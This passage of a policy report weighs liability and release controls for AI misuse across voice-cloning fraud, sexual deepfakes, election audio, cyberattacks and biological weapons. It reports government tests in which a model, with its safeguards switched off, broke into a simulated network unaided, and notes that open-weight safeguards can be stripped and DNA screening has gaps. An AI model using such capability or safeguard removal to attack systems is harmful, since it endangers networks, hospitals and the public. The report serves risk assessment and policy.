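Extending liability would also reduce privacy. Advertiser checks require platforms to hold more identity documents, which criminals could steal. Liability for private messages would be worse, because it would give platforms a reason to read them or weaken their encryption. Limiting liability to paid adverts avoids most of this harm, but doesn't cover fraud in which the criminal contacts the victim directly.

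Proving who caused a loss is often hard. The gang might have taken the grandson's voice from his voicemail greeting instead of his profile, and the grandmother might have believed the caller even without the spoofed number. If 70% of victims called from spoofed numbers would have paid anyway, the spoofing caused only 30% of the losses, or an average of £1,500 of each £5,000 loss. Fixed shares would avoid arguments about each case, but would sometimes charge a firm for a loss it couldn't have prevented.

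Smaller firms may also struggle with duties written for large ones. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser, which is trivial for a car maker's account but could exceed a small platform's profit from a local plumber. In *Scams Prevention Framework codes and rules* (2026), DECA, an Australian digital-economy industry body, objects to applying rules designed for banks and social media to other businesses. It also warns that the draft rules could entrench debanking, in which banks refuse to serve whole types of customer.

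If small platforms were exempt, fraudsters could move to them, just as some fraud moved to British payment firms that had no name check. A better compromise would be to require basic checks from every platform but cap small platforms' liability.

Check My Ads, an American non-profit, wants common checks for the same reason. It supports a model state law called the SAFE Platforms Act and wants every platform to verify advertisers before they can run adverts. *Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams* (2026) reports its argument that scammers move from platform to platform because there is no standard process.

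### Should model developers pay too?

A company that sells voice cloning as an online service can cheaply check the speaker's consent and the customer's identity. A law could reasonably hold the company liable if it skipped those checks and a fraudster used the clone. The developer of an open-weight model can't check each user, so it has to take most of its precautions before release.

Free distribution also makes it harder to cover the cost of claims. Suppose courts made Alibaba pay £5 million a year for fraud committed with Qwen3-TTS. That would be about 78p per download at the 534,049 monthly downloads recorded for the smaller model, but Alibaba has no download fee from which to recover the money. It might stop publishing voice models, but fraudsters would keep their copies. Developers who have no money or are beyond the courts' reach could keep publishing them.

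A victim would also have to show which model the fraudster had used. Most telephone calls aren't recorded, and several models could produce a similar voice. California's Supreme Court faced a comparable problem in 1980, when women harmed by a drug couldn't identify which manufacturer had supplied it. The court let them claim damages from manufacturers according to market share. Download counts would be a poor substitute for market share because a whole gang can use one download. Even if the victim identified the model, its developer could argue that the gang would otherwise have used another.

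Responsibility is even less clear when someone else has modified the model. If a developer withholds the part of a model that takes in new voices and a stranger trains a replacement, holding the developer liable for the resulting fraud would punish it for a sensible precaution. The stranger is more responsible but may be anonymous or unable to pay. A site that hosts the modified model is easier to find, and the EU's approach to platforms could work here too, making the site liable only if it ignored a warning.

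The EU's new Product Liability Directive will do little for scam victims. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the £5,000 the grandmother lost.

A narrow duty would be easier to justify. Developers could owe compensation if they skipped a cheap precaution before release that would probably have prevented the loss. Few precautions for a new voice-cloning model would be likely to prevent losses today, because fraudsters can use older models instead. The case for liability would be stronger if a developer neither tested the first model able to run an entire scam call by itself nor warned banks and telephone companies before releasing it.

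## Applying the same steps to harms without a payment

Voice-cloning fraud is easier to control than most misuse of AI. It happens often enough that banks can count cases and learn which checks work. Banks can also refund the money victims lose and stop the transfer that fraudsters usually need. Sexual deepfakes, fake political audio, cyberattacks and biological weapons lack some or all of these features, so the same steps lead to different controls.

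### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are also very common. Kamachee and colleagues cite a count of more than 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers of such images in September 2023. Ofcom (2026) reports an estimate by SWGfL, the charity that runs Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline, that over 369,000 women in the UK experience intimate image abuse each year, though this includes abuse involving real photographs.

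The victim makes no payment that a bank could stop, and compensation wouldn't make her classmates forget what they saw. Apart from restrictions on the models and the sites that host them, the main control is to make platforms remove the images.

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 covers nonconsensual intimate images, whether real or AI-generated. People who post them can face criminal penalties. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) gives the civil penalty as $53,088 per violation.

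In Britain, creating or requesting one of these images without the person's consent also became an offence in February 2026, according to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images*. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lists a 48-hour removal duty for platforms and a new offence of making or supplying "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude images of real people. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) notes that such a tool can be "information in electronic form". That wording might cover the weights of a model modified for this purpose.

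#### Do platforms comply?

One test of X suggests that platforms respond to legal pressure. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) describes how researchers uploaded 50 AI-generated nude images of fictional people, then reported half as copyright violations and half under X's own policy on non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others in three weeks. Most victims can't rely on copyright, however, because the person who made the image may own it. The original paper, *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), adds that some sites give victims no way to contact them.

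The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives every victim a legal claim like the one that worked on X. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* reports that 15 of the 16 platforms checked in May 2026 had some way to report such images. This doesn't show how quickly the platforms act on reports. The FTC also warned 12 nudification sites that they appeared to have no reporting process.

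In Britain, Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) reports that the regulator had been in contact with 25 high-risk services by late October. Several were adopting software that detects known images, and several others had blocked British visitors. Blocking hides an image from most people near a British victim, but people in other countries can still see it. Ofcom had also opened two investigations.

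#### Did the American law deter anyone?

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) looked for a change after the House of Representatives passed the Act on 28 April 2025. A week later MrDeepfakes, a leading site for these images, closed. The study followed two unnamed pornography sites and a request board on the anonymous forum 4chan until the end of September 2025. To estimate what would have happened without these events, it combined other sexual sections of each site into a "synthetic control", weighted to match the deepfake section's earlier activity.

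| Section | Weekly posts compared with the estimate | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes | +737 | Yes |
| Site B, AI-generated | +103 | Yes |
| Site B, fakes | +17 | No |
| Site B, celebrities | −65 | No |
| 4chan, requests | +3,294 | Uncertain, with only nine boards for comparison |

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board, 86% asked someone to make a sexual deepfake, often of a girlfriend, wife, colleague or classmate.

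Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved activity to other sites, but better AI tools may have caused much of the increase there. By their own figures, MrDeepfakes had about 49,000 posts over seven years, or roughly 130 a week, so its users could hardly account for 737 extra posts a week on Site A alone. The synthetic control wouldn't have removed the effect of better tools, because they produce more deepfakes without producing more of the other pornography used for comparison. The study is good evidence that the law's passage didn't noticeably deter people on these sites. It ended before the 48-hour duty began, so it can't show whether removal works.

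#### Why removal can't undo exposure

A platform can meet the 48-hour deadline after most of the harm has happened. Suppose an image spreads through a school, and half of its remaining views take place every 12 hours. If the victim reports it as soon as it starts spreading and the platform takes the full 48 hours, 94% of the views will take place before the image is removed. With a 12-hour deadline, half of them still could. IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn* quotes Hanna Basha, a lawyer who has represented a victim, asking why the limit isn't 24 or 12 hours.

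Removal helps more when an image would otherwise stay online for years. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* describes victims' fear that the image will appear whenever an employer or a new partner searches for their name. But the victim has to find and report each image, and a model can quickly make more. Software can block a known image by comparing its digital fingerprint with a database, but a newly generated image won't match. Victims also can't report images in private groups they can't see.

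Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University told Indicator that the short removal deadline, large fines and legal protection for mistaken removals all encourage platforms to delete content before checking the complaint. People could exploit this to get lawful sexual material or political speech taken down.

### Fake political audio

A 48-hour rule would have been nearly useless against the fake Biden calls, which went out two days before the New Hampshire primary. Telephone companies could have stopped some of the calls, but no one could take back the message once voters had heard it. The FCC fined Steve Kramer over the calls eight months later, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025.

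The harm is also harder to measure than stolen money, because nobody can count the votes that a recording changed. Biden would have won easily even if each of the 9,581 calls had kept a supporter at home, but that many lost votes could decide a close local election.

Election rules must allow satire and honest argument, so fast removal is harder to justify than it is for sexual images. A 2024 California law would have required large platforms to remove certain deceptive election content within 72 hours of a report. A federal judge struck it down in August 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230.

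British law acts against the person who makes the false statement. It is an offence to publish a false statement of fact about a candidate's character or conduct in order to affect an election, unless the publisher had reasonable grounds to believe it. The offence covers a leaflet as well as a cloned voice. In 2010 a court cancelled the election of the MP Phil Woolas because of false statements in his campaign leaflets, and voters chose a replacement the following January.

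Bernardi and colleagues list rerunning an election as an extreme remedy, alongside public investigations. A new vote is closer to a refund than anything available to the victim of a sexual deepfake, but it is expensive, and voters may still believe the fake recording. A quick denial from the candidate is cheaper and works best if voters already know that anyone can fake a voice. However, that knowledge also helps politicians dismiss genuine recordings.

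### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are frequent, and some end in a ransom payment that a bank or cryptocurrency exchange might stop. In others, attackers steal secrets or shut down a hospital without asking for money. The most general downstream control is patching, which means fixing a software flaw before an attacker uses it.

Defenders have to patch a software flaw before attackers exploit it. Someone finds the flaw and tells the software's maker, the maker writes and tests a patch, and every user then has to install it. AI can help defenders find flaws sooner, but it can help attackers too, and publishing a patch alerts them to the flaw before many users have installed it.

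#### What the strongest closed models can do

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the results of its hardest test so far in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The test used a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which specialists had reviewed for security and had no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

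*OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 attempts before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Britain's cybersecurity agency told organisations to reassess their resilience.

The test was easier than a real attack because no security team was watching the network and a set-up error gave the models a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary OpenAI customer could do. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so testing without them would be realistic for a future open model of equal ability.

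#### How soon do open models follow?

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, between March and June 2027.

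That date is only a projection. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says this still fits the estimated lag of four to seven months. A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind could complete tasks only about 36% to 55% as long as those the leading models could complete.

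The delay helps if defenders use it. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw on the day the model is released, and the software's maker publishes a patch a month later. The table shows how many users would still be exposed when an open model could find the same flaw.

| Open model's lag | If half of the remaining users patch each month | If half patch every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 0.2% | 35% |
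| 7 months | 2% | 50% |
| 4 months | 13% | 71% |

Even a four-month head start is useful to people whose phones update automatically, but it does much less for a hospital that can't easily switch off its equipment to update it. A government could therefore reduce the harm by paying for faster updates as well as by asking developers to delay open releases. Backups and spare systems help after an attack, but they can't make stolen medical records private again.

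### Biological weapons

Biological attacks are too rare for anyone to learn from a monthly series of cases, and a single attack could kill so many people that society would rather not learn by trial and error.

One downstream control is DNA-synthesis screening. Laboratories buy custom-made DNA from specialist companies. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with sequences from dangerous organisms and checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Like a bank's payment check, screening works whether or not an AI model advised the customer.

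Some DNA suppliers don't screen their orders. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen, has put its share of world capacity at about 80%. Banks that stopped 80% of fraudulent payments might prevent most of the losses, but screening 80% of DNA orders offers less protection because a determined customer needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. A 2024 American framework tied screening to federal research funding, so it didn't cover purely private buyers.

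Some laboratories also have machines that make DNA on site. A company can't normally see what its customers order elsewhere. Screening software needs regular updates too. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) found that the software missed some AI-redesigned proteins, and that patches corrected most of the problem. Screening also doesn't help if someone obtains a pathogen without ordering DNA.

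#### Did AI help novices in the laboratory?

The best direct evidence on what AI adds comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the other had only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

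These models clearly didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. But only about nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Reliably detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% would take more than 300 people in each group. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated a benefit of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

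The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists or the much stronger models released since. It is still useful because it compared what people could do with AI to what they could already do without it, as the marginal-risk test requires. Researchers could repeat it with each major generation of models.

### When release controls deserve more weight

The misuses differ in how often they happen, whether anyone can repair the damage, and who can stop them after a model has spread.

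| Misuse | Frequency | Can anyone reverse the harm? | Who can stop it downstream? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-cloning fraud | High | The financial loss, through a refund | Banks and telephone companies |
| Sexual deepfakes | High | No, but removal limits further viewing | Platforms and search engines, outside private groups |
| Fake political audio | Occasional, mostly near elections | Rarely, through a new election | Telephone companies and platforms, if they act within hours |
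| Cyberattacks | High, though very large ones are rare | Partly, through backups and repairs | Software makers and network operators |
| Biological weapons | Extremely low | No | DNA suppliers and health agencies, with gaps |

The case for release controls gets stronger as the harm becomes rarer, larger and harder to reverse, and as downstream chokepoints disappear.

Rarity matters because it keeps people from learning which controls work. A bank can see within months whether a new payment check reduces losses. If an attack has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, a control that halves the chance would probably have no visible effect in anyone's lifetime. Size matters because a company can't pay more compensation than it owns, so liability does little to deter it from risking losses far larger than that. If nobody can reverse the harm, prevention is the only way to limit it.

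Chokepoints determine how much additional harm a release control can prevent. Suppose a new model would cause £100 million of harm without any other defence. If downstream controls stop 90% of that harm, withholding the model prevents at most the remaining £10 million. If they stop only 20%, withholding it could prevent up to £80 million.

These considerations can conflict. Sexual deepfakes are common, but their harm is irreversible, so filtering training data is worth more for an image model than for a voice model. Severity gives the strongest reason to act on biological harms, but the evidence that open models have added to the danger so far is weakest there. For cyberattacks, a short delay may be enough if people install patches during it. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the narrowing gap between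 open-weight and frontier models leaves defenders less time to prepare.

#### Could this justify restricting almost anything?

A regulator could abuse this reasoning. Suppose a pandemic would kill 10 million people and a new model raises its probability by one in a million. The regulator could justify withholding the model by citing an expected harm of ten deaths, even though no experiment can distinguish an increase of one in a million from one in a billion. At one in a billion, the expected harm would be a hundredth of a death. The same calculation could justify restricting a textbook. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024).

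The problem gets worse if no evidence can count against a restriction. Özcan and colleagues argue that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". They are right that it proves little, but it is still weak evidence of safety. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10% a year, there would be a 73% chance of going three years without one. If the annual chance were 50%, three years without one would be surprising.

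To answer most of this objection, regulators should require evidence of marginal risk, not just a frightening estimate. They should also account for the restriction's downsides, including medical research it might delay, since speculative estimates of lives saved can support openness just as easily.

The more a restriction would sacrifice, the stronger the evidence for it should be. Filtering hazardous biology out of the training data sacrifices little, so a modest suspicion of harm may be enough. Withholding a general-purpose model from everyone needs much stronger evidence, a fixed review date and a specified result that would end the restriction. The novice trial is one source of such evidence. Its result counts against withholding models like those of mid-2025 on the grounds that they help beginners. If a larger trial found that a newer model clearly helped beginners, that would be a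 reason to keep that model's weights private.
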